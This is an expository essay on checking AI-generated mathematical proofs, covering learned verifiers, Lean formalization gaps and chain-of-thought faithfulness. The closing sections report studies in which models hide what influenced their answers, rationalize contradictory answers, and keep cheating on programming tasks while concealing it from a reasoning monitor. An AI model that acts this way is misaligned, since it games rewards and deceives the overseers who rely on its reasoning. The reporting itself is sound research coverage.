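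In general, if a share p of the proofs offered is correct and the verifier accepts a share f of the faulty ones, then the faulty share of accepted proofs is

f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + ap).

With the same verifier, this share changes enormously with p, which statisticians call the base rate:

| Correct among the proofs offered | Faulty among the proofs accepted |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
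| 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 85% |

When only 10% of proofs are correct, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 190 faulty proofs if it is to bring the faulty share of accepted proofs down to 5%. Learned verifiers are most useful on hard problems, where generators usually fail and correct proofs are rarest.

### From ProcessBench to Hard2Verify

For some time, the standard tests of step-level checking were ProcessBench and PRMBench. *Hard2Verify*, which researchers at Salesforce published in October 2025, was meant to be closer to the work that verifiers now have to do:

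| | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Grade school to olympiad | Mostly easy | Recent olympiads |
| Open-ended problems | 10.3% | None | 78.5% |
| Where the errors come from | Models' own mistakes | A model inserts them into correct solutions | Models' own mistakes |
| What the labels mark | First error | Every step | Every step |

An open-ended problem, such as a request for a proof, has no short answer that a verifier could check against a memorized one. The Salesforce team had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from ten competitions, and kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Mathematically trained annotators labeled each step, using the official solutions as a reference, and each label went through three rounds of review. The work took over 500 hours. The annotators judged 780 steps (42%) incorrect because they were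 wrong, lacked sufficient justification, or relied on an earlier mistake.

The team then tested 29 verifiers. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a balanced F1 of 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the new set. Llama-3.3-70B, a general language model, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 did best, scoring 89.5 for judging whole solutions, 85.8 for labeling steps, and 69.7 when asked directly for the first error.

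ProcessBench no longer separates good verifiers well. In tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 beat the small model trained on human labels by less than two points on this benchmark. On PRMBench, it stayed below 50 and led even the untrained small model by only about six points. PRMBench is not saturated, but such a narrow gap between two very unequal models suggests that something other than skill at checking limits the scores. The cause could be a mismatch between the benchmark's labels and the models' criteria for an error.

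Learned verifiers can still improve somewhat on Hard2Verify and on IMO-GradingBench, a set of graded olympiad proofs. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 85.4% on IMO-GradingBench. If that means it correctly judges 85.4% of correct proofs and 85.4% of faulty ones, then about 61% of the proofs it accepts would be faulty when only 10% of the proofs it checks are correct.

Research mathematics is harder to turn into a benchmark. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, has ten problems from specialists, at least a couple of which had been open for years before the specialists solved them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to check without expert review. Ten problems are also too few to measure a verifier's accuracy. A verifier that misjudges a quarter of such proofs would still judge all ten correctly about 6% of the time.

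### Weak verifiers accept almost everything

The averages in *Hard2Verify* hide a large difference between the two kinds of mistake. Balanced accuracy A and balanced F1 F together determine the two underlying rates, which are A ± √(A² − AF). The paper's remarks about each model's habits settle which rate is which in the following cases. For labeling single steps, this gives approximately:

| Verifier | Balanced F1 | Correct steps accepted | Faulty steps accepted |
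|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 98% | 90% |

The weaker verifiers rarely reject a correct step, but only because they rarely reject anything. For anyone who wants soundness, accepting wrong steps is worse than rejecting correct ones, and a process that relied on such a verifier would seem to work until an expert read the proofs.

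The Salesforce team examined errors that Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, had missed as a verifier. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. Everything written in such a proof may be plausible, so the verifier has to detect that something is missing.

These error rates matter more when the generator is weak. Only 4 of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 were entirely correct. GPT-5, the best verifier of whole solutions, was right about roughly 94% of one group, either the correct or the faulty solutions, and 86% of the other, but the averages do not show which rate applies to which group. If one solution in 18 is correct, between 56% and 72% of the solutions GPT-5 accepted would be faulty. This range is probably too high for Claude Sonnet 4, because all three verifiers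 the team compared caught its errors more easily than those of other generators.

### Length and self-checking

Longer proofs give a verifier more chances to make a mistake, but its accuracy can fall less than multiplying per-step rates would suggest. Solutions in Hard2Verify average 9.3 steps. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had an independent 88% chance of accepting each correct step, it would accept only about 31% of correct solutions of that length. It actually accepted at least 81% of correct solutions. So the correct steps it rejected must be concentrated in a few correct solutions or in solutions that also contain a real error.

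The verifier rejects far fewer correct proofs than one would expect, which is good for completeness. Length can still cause problems, because the verifier has only one chance to reject a long proof with a single subtle gap, compared with several chances when a solution has several faulty steps.

A model might also be too lenient when checking its own work. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps it had written and 85% of those by GPT-5. It was also worst at catching errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 was worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions too, so those errors may be harder to detect. With only three models, it is hard to separate bias toward a model's own work from the difficulty of the errors.

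For most problems in the same paper, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly, and the Salesforce team concluded that verifying tends to be easier than solving. This comparison is a weak test of self-checking, because a model that accepted all its own steps would get the same share on both measures. A model that judges better than it writes must catch some of its errors, but it may still miss many.

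### Splitting a proof into parts

One way to improve a verifier is to give it less to check at a time. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues first turn a solution into a graph, where each statement is a point and arrows lead to it from the statements it depends on. A language model then checks the statements, premises before conclusions. A statement passes if all its premises have passed and the model accepts the inference from them. The process usually stops at the first failure.

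In the faulty proof about √2, step 4 depends on n² = 2m² from step 2 and n = 2k from step 3. A verifier that receives only those two equations and the claim 2k² = 2m² just has to check simple algebra. It isn't given the true conclusion, which might otherwise make the argument seem convincing.

Drawing the graph is difficult because prose seldom states which earlier lines a step uses. If the program leaves out a premise, the verifier may reject a correct step. Fang and colleagues therefore allow larger units. For arithmetic with a clear structure, they check single statements against their direct premises. For the ordinary prose in ProcessBench, they check one paragraph at a time and supply all the paragraphs before it. They report that adapting the units in this way beat both checking the whole solution at once and earlier methods of splitting.

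A milder form of splitting gave mixed results on Hard2Verify. The Salesforce team asked 23 language models for the first faulty step in two ways. They either requested its number directly or had the model label every step, and then took the first one labeled incorrect. Balanced F1 rose for 12 models when they labeled every step and fell for the other 11:

| Verifier | Asked for the first error | Asked to label every step |
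|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 11.9 |

Labeling more steps tended to help strong models, perhaps because they had to look at each line, but it does not help a model that accepts nearly every step.

### Repeated votes and longer critiques

Another common remedy is to run the verifier several times and take a majority vote. The Salesforce team tested this on Hard2Verify by running gpt-oss-20B 32 times on each solution with little time to reason, then simulating votes among 4 to 16 of the results. Voting did not meaningfully improve on a single run. Letting the same model reason for longer, however, raised its balanced F1 for labeling steps from 59.7 to 70.9. With longer reasoning, the larger gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 to 74.6, and GPT-5's score rose by about 12% in relative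 terms.

The team's explanation is that steps have to be checked in order, so one careful reading works better than many rushed ones. There is also a statistical reason. Voting removes a verifier's random mistakes but reinforces the ones it usually makes. Suppose that on each run a verifier has a 30% chance of accepting one faulty step and a 70% chance of accepting another. A majority of 15 independent runs will accept the first only 5% of the time but the second 95% of the time, so the average acceptance rate is still 50%.

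A stricter rule is to require every run to accept, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did with its 64 critiques of each proof. If a single critique has a 10% chance of catching a certain fault, the chance that 64 independent ones all miss it is about 0.1%. But this rule reduces completeness. If each critique has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm about a correct proof, that proof will pass all 64 only 27% of the time, unless another check filters out the false alarms. More runs also don't help with a fault that the verifier can never detect.

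Written reasoning probably explains much of the gap between process reward models and the best language models. No process reward model in the Salesforce tests scored above 37.3 for finding the first error, while gpt-oss-120B, which reasons before it answers, scored 60.6. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence. The gains from longer reasoning are better evidence because they were measured by comparing each model with itself.

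### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The company published them faster than anyone could review them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and the release included Lean versions of many proofs. The company called the manuscripts "raw research data" and warned that results without a formal proof might contain faults.

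About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported from the repository. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports 300 at release, which matches that percentage if each manuscript counts as one main result. Coverage may be thinner in some fields. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts connected with number theory, thought seven were relevant, and found only one with a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

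Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses. Some of the corrected errors had invalidated a manuscript's conclusions.

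Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae credits outside experts. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's own checks, although even an internal audit would have caught a sign error only the day after publication.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This is not an estimate of the error rate, because it counts only problems found within days, and at least one of the corrections concerned an outdated citation. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, wrote in his blog post *Slopocalypse* (2026) that some of the proofs were "just wrong", judging by what mathematicians were posting online. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but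 some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the manuscripts without Lean proofs.

The withdrawals fit that worry. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* places all three in a cluster that had no Lean proofs. But one sign error caused all three, so they count as a single case. About 58% of the manuscripts lacked Lean proofs, so an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would more likely than not have been in one of those anyway. A breakdown of the 14 revised manuscripts by whether they had Lean proofs would be much stronger evidence. The case does illustrate how an error in a prose proof can spread when a model builds one manuscript on another. Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that the error spread, and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

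A learned verifier might have helped mathematicians decide what to read, but the one reported attempt is not reassuring. Melissa Lee of Monash University had GPT-5.6 Sol assess one of the headline results. According to 24tv.ua, the model's output described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite or submit for publication without a full expert audit. This doesn't show that the result is wrong, because a model may reject any claimed solution to a problem that its training data describe as famously unsolved. For the same reason, the models tested by Yeadon and colleagues flagged flawless solutions when given a false answer to compare them with. A useful review would have to name a faulty step that an expert could check.

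Publishing the problems that the model failed to solve would also help. It attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The 372 published families amount to about 9% of that number, though a family is not quite the same as a problem. If the model wrote a confident proof for most of the 4,000, whoever or whatever selected proofs for publication faced a base rate close to the 10% in the earlier example, but the task was much easier if the model usually admitted failure. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems, mainly for open science.

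### Human referees also make mistakes

Defenders of learned verifiers can reply that human referees, the alternative for most mathematics, also make mistakes. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four color theorem for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The pilot by Yeadon and colleagues showed that the people who label benchmarks also disagree about errors.

People can also reject correct proofs. One of Lee's senior colleagues tried to read an OpenAI manuscript on a problem he had long liked, and found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Either could be turning down a correct proof, and a model that keeps checking a manuscript even when it is hard to follow might do better.

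Famous mistakes like Kempe's do not give an error rate for referees, and a fair comparison would have people and models judge the same proofs. Even if their error rates were equal, machine-written proofs would be less trustworthy than journal articles, because referees normally see much better submissions. Suppose that 90% of the papers a journal receives are correct, and that its referees accept 90% of correct papers and 5% of faulty ones. Then only 0.6% of its published papers are faulty. If a verifier has the same error rates but only 10% of the proofs it judges are correct, a third of the proofs it accepts are faulty. To match the journal while still accepting 90% of correct proofs, it would have to accept no more than about one in 1,600 faulty ones.

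## Whether a checked proof vouches for the written reasoning

The three views also disagree about translation. A kernel certifies that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but people usually want to know about a text. They may ask whether its main claim is true, whether its argument holds, or why the model gave the answer it did. Three gaps separate the kernel's verdict from these questions:

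- The formal statement may not mean what its author intended.
- The formal proof may not follow the written argument.
- The written argument may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

Someone who only wants to use a theorem can ignore the second and third gaps. The second matters to a mathematician who wants to learn a method from a paper, and the third to a hospital that reads a model's reasoning to decide how much to trust it.

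### A theorem about nothing

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, says that every even whole number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. Here is a Lean version with one wrong symbol:

| Lean | English |
|---|---|
| `theorem goldbach (n : ℕ)` | For every natural number n |
| `(h₁ : 2 < n)` | that is above 2 |
| `(h₂ : ∀ k : ℕ, n = 2 * k) :` | and equals 2k for every k, |
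| `∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n` | there are primes p and q that add up to n. |

The second hypothesis should begin with ∃ ("for some") instead of ∀ ("for every"). As written, it applies to k = 0 and gives n = 0, which contradicts the first hypothesis. No number satisfies both hypotheses, so the theorem is true but doesn't apply to any number. The one-line proof, `by have h := h₂ 0; omega`, uses `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, to derive the contradiction.

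Lean accepts this theorem, and `#print axioms` shows nothing suspicious. Comparator would pass it too if the challenge file contained the same wrong symbol. A simple way to catch the mistake is to look for a number that satisfies the hypotheses. No number does, although 4 would if the symbol were correct.

That test fails when the mistake is in a definition. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that is, in essence, the following. Let n be the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. So Lean takes r to be 1 and accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, although r is undefined in the text.

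They replace x + y = n with more complicated equations and show that no program can always tell whether such an n exists, even if it could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program ever stops). They conclude that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. This is a worst-case result. A cautious translator could still avoid this mistake by refusing a definition unless it can prove that the object exists, though it would also reject some meaningful texts.

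Translators have failed in practice on much easier material. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the code. Jack McCarthy wrote that he could not find a single accurate statement in one book, although Meta's paper counted 56% of the book's target statements as formalized. Brian Nugent reported that the algebraic geometry part proved only what Mathlib already contained. These complaints cover only part of the library, so they do not give an overall error rate. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI models.

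### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim, but supporters of formal checking reasonably point out that reading a short statement is far easier than reading a long proof. For the Riemann Hypothesis, readers had to check one line and the definitions behind it instead of 17 million lines.

This works if the definitions are as easy to trust as the statement, like Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. A one-line theorem about newly defined objects can require reading many pages of definitions.

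It also helps to have few statements to check. At two minutes each, Meta's 45,000 declarations would take one reader 1,500 hours. Step-by-step systems such as HERMES have the same problem on a smaller scale. HERMES leaves the comparison to a language model that reads a back-translation.

People have to agree on what a claim means before they can say whether a formal statement captures it, and in the Yang–Mills case they did not agree on the meaning.

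### The Yang–Mills announcement

Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe every known fundamental force except gravity. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had proved that the four-dimensional theory makes mathematical sense without approximations. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for a proof that the theory exists and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

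On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced proofs that several theories of this kind exist, including quantum chromodynamics, which describes the strong nuclear force, and a "unified completion of the Standard Model". The company described the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which has no matter particles, as a subproblem of this work and as part of the Clay problem. According to OpenAI, its models wrote the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, and the company finished formalizing it in Lean on 16 October. Peter Woit, the Columbia physicist who had criticized OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, quotes the announcement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

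OpenAI kept the 1,147-page written proof private and asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, to lead a review. Gross recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, as Троицкий вариант's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) reported. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on publishing results called for the details to be released immediately.

According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November after checking that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponds to the problem. In effect, they checked the statement themselves and relied on Lean's kernel to check the proof. They published the code but not the written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand".

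Woit objected that OpenAI's code proves existence by compactness alone, which Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the prize problem excludes. Under that description, such a proof counts only if other techniques establish properties of the resulting theory, such as the mass gap. Woit called OpenAI's claim to have solved part of the problem extremely misleading.

A compactness argument shows that some of the approximations in a sequence converge to a limit, often without revealing much about that limit. For example, any infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has a subsequence that converges, but this general theorem doesn't determine whether the limit is above zero. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, one subsequence converges to 0 and another to 1. A physical theory obtained in this way may likewise lack the properties that make it useful.

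The reviewers hold that the proof completes the existence half of the problem and leaves the mass gap open. OpenAI made the same claim about existence in its announcement. Jaffe's role as a reviewer supports their position, because he helped write the exclusion. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", but a result can be a milestone without being half of the prize problem. According to the official description, constructing the theory even on a compact space (one of finite extent) would be a major breakthrough. Witten's comment is therefore also consistent with Woit's reading.

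To answer Woit, the reviewers would have to show which properties of the limit the Lean theorem establishes and argue that these satisfy the official description. That description is an essay in English, so both sides can accept that the kernel checked the proof and still disagree about what the essay means. The released code also covers only pure Yang–Mills theory, so it does not support OpenAI's larger claims about quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model.

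OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations raised a similar question. Howlett (2026) writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the Clay prize, but only through a "controversial loophole".

### Two proofs of the Navier–Stokes theorem

The Navier–Stokes announcement also showed the second gap. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page written proof that solutions to the equations can break down in finite time. The accompanying repository described its Lean code as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper, so a reader could easily assume that Lean had checked the paper's argument.

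On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, reported that it had not. They compared individual bounds in the paper with the closest Lean theorems they could find, by hand and with the help of GPT-6 Astra. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking.

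The first mismatch is in a lemma about functions on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. Given a smooth function F with average zero, the task is to find a function φ whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. The paper and the code both bound the size of φ and its derivatives up to order m, but they need different information about F:

| | Derivatives of F needed |
|---|---|
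| Written proof | up to order m + 4 |
| Lean proof | up to order m + 5 |

Both proofs break F into waves with different frequencies k. Each extra bounded derivative of F reduces the maximum size of a wave by a factor of about |k|. Solving for φ loses one of these factors, so with four extra derivatives the terms are no larger than about 1/|k|³. The number of waves near a given frequency grows in proportion to |k|, so their total behaves like a sum of 1/|k|², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a ready-made bound with terms of size 1/|k|⁴, which requires a fifth derivative.

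This difference is probably harmless. F is infinitely smooth, so a fifth derivative always exists. The paper's short argument for four looks right, but Lean has checked only the weaker bound.

The second, more substantial mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of a Navier–Stokes problem must have the same velocity. The paper cites a published theorem about a property of the Riesz transform, an operation on functions, for a class of functions called L^{3/2}. The Lean proof instead uses the same property for the class L², where it is much easier to prove, and introduces another derivative so that it can work in L². As a result, its bound contains a quantity that the paper's bound does not, and Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

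They also explain why such mismatches are to be expected. A model that has to produce a formal proof revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the stated theorem, and nothing in this procedure rewards it for following the paper. If the paper contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from the paper.

In a small test, the team gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model silently corrected the factorization and returned a valid proof. It would probably also correct the faulty proof about √2, replacing 2k² with 4k², and Lean would then accept the formal version even though the written proof is wrong.

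OpenAI confirmed the Navier–Stokes discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports the company's explanation that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, and his team does not claim that the written proof is wrong. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the written proof to be correct.

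OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but if there are two proofs, Lean has not checked the one mathematicians are trying to read. This matters because they want more than the truth of the theorem. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper. Someone who borrows a lemma from the paper cannot rely on the Lean check unless Lean has checked a proof of that same lemma.

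### Saying where the two proofs differ

Formalizations normally depart from the written proof in places, even when done carefully. *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* (2026) follows standard textbook proofs and notes where it departs from them. It sometimes replaces a hypothesis with one that is easier to state in Lean, gives explicitly a constant that the textbook left implicit, or reorganizes an argument as an induction. Because these changes are noted, a reader can tell which parts of the textbook the formal proof supports.

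A supplement to *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) also says explicitly that, although Lean has verified the theorem with only the standard axioms, the formal proof "does not check these proof units" and differs from them at some steps. OpenAI could have prevented much of the confusion with a similar sentence.

One could also discard the original text and write a new one from the formal proof. People were using AI agents to do this within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code. But the new text is also a translation, and Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody has to check whether it is faithful. The kernel would not detect an error in the new text any more than it would in the original.

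### How often translators repair the text

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) measured how often models change a proof while translating it. They made 2,637 small edits to problems from two standard collections, miniF2F and MATH-500. In a proof that goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, the edit might change 14 to 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16 so that Lean can expose the false step, whereas a model that "reverts" the edit changes it back to 14.

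Some edits changed a number, and others replaced a symbol with its opposite, such as + with −. A third kind deleted the justification for a step but kept its conclusion, in which case a faithful translation leaves the conclusion unproved. The team gave the edited texts to seven models, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each output as faithful, reverted or unclear. These are the shares of faithful outputs on miniF2F, leaving out the unclear ones:

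| What the edit changed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ProofBridge |
|---|---|---|
| A number in the statement | 22.8% | 78.6% |
| A symbol in the statement | 23.3% | 80.0% |
| A number in the proof | 4.1% | 39.4% |
| A symbol in the proof | 8.3% | 44.9% |
| The justification for a step | 21.4% | 13.6% |

Two of the seven models tested, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, were built to translate proofs. Across both collections, ProofBridge kept 41.8% of the number and symbol edits in proofs, and ProofFlow kept 26.1%. The other five models averaged 6.3%. Every model followed edits to the statement more often than the same kind of edit to the proof, probably because a model that tries to prove the statement doesn't need to follow the written proof.

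Lean's kernel is sound for formal proofs, but a system that translates a text and then runs the kernel is not sound for the text. If someone used ProofBridge to check written proofs, and Lean accepted every proof that ProofBridge repaired, the check would pass about 58% of texts with a single wrong number or symbol. The real figure would be lower, but only because many repaired proofs fail to compile for other reasons. As a learned verifier on Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a share of faulty steps close to 58%, though the two tasks differ.

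The instructions may explain part of this result, because Gui and colleagues asked the models for Lean code that compiles, and a false step has no valid proof. They suggest that prompts or training that reward keeping the errors and gaps in the written reasoning could help. Models can also easily recall the original versions of well-known competition problems.

The models often failed to translate correct proofs too. The team paraphrased each problem and its proof in four ways without changing the mathematics. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B gave a fully correct translation for 1.2% of the original miniF2F texts and 12.7% of the texts in one paraphrased version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate ranged from 17.2% to 22.5%. A failed translation is therefore weak evidence against a proof, since the same proof might have been translated correctly if it were worded differently.

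### Who judges the translation

Cabral and colleagues scored fidelity in more detail. Their system, ProofFlow, graphs which steps depend on which and turns each step into a Lean lemma. Their metric, ProofScore, combines whether each step passes Lean's type checker, whether it keeps the meaning of the written step, and whether the formal proof has the same dependencies as the original. On 184 undergraduate-level problems, ProofFlow scored 0.545 out of 1, compared with 0.123 for translating whole proofs at once. Preserving the structure helps, but tests by Gui and colleagues show that ProofFlow still repairs most of the errors it is given.

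StepFun-Formalizer, a model by Wu, Huang and colleagues, translates only statements, which allows a more mechanical test. The researchers compare its output with an existing formal version of the same statement. A translation counts as correct if a program can derive each version from the other with a limited set of tactics. On its first attempt, the largest model passed this test for 40.5% of the statements in FormalMATH-Lite and 26.7% of those in ProverBench. Two equivalent statements still fail the test if the program cannot find both derivations.

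Even here, somebody had to decide that the existing version was right. A new theorem has no such version, so a person or a model has to compare the formal statement with the English directly, and either can make mistakes. Gui and colleagues used a model to judge whether each formal proof matched the written one. A second model agreed with it on 84.5% of 200 translations. When the researchers checked 100 of the first model's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 90.

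Formal checking was meant to replace fallible judgments with mechanical ones. But checking written reasoning still requires a fallible judgment about how to express the text formally, before the kernel has anything to check. If that judgment is wrong one time in ten, even a perfect kernel can't make the verdict on the text more reliable.

### What the model computed

The third gap is that a written argument can be valid in every step and still not be the reason for the model's answer. A perfect translation would not close this gap.

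In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

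Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues found similar behavior without planted hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether one thing is larger than another and, separately, whether the second is larger than the first. Some models answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this systematically on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did so on 0.04%. The rate varies greatly between models and kinds of question.

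Critiques can be unfaithful too. When the models tested by Yeadon and colleagues blamed a step in a flawless solution, a false answer key had usually changed their verdict.

Written reasoning may be a more faithful record of a model's computation on hard problems. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model sometimes cannot solve a task without writing down intermediate results. In those cases, the text has to contain part of the computation. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but it probably cannot do a fifty-step calculation without writing anything down. Even then, the text may leave out something else that influenced the answer.

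If each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones, the conclusion holds, regardless of why the model wrote those steps. The kernel can therefore check a proof without information about where it came from, and so can a learned verifier that judges validity.

Whether the trace gives the model's actual reasons matters when people use it for oversight, that is, to learn what a model is doing and predict what it will do next. Suppose a model recommends a drug because its instructions mention that the hospital has a large stock, but then writes a valid argument from the patient's test results and published trials. A verifier should accept every step, and the drug may well suit this patient. But a doctor who concludes from the trace that the model bases its recommendations on test results may trust it with the next patient, for whom the same drug could be harmful.

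Training can make a model's written reasoning a less useful guide to what the model is doing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often revealed its plans in its chain of thought. They report that when they penalized such thoughts heavily, the model learned to keep cheating without writing them down. Training with a learned verifier that scores each step for validity is different from penalizing thoughts about cheating, but it also rewards a model for how its reasoning reads.
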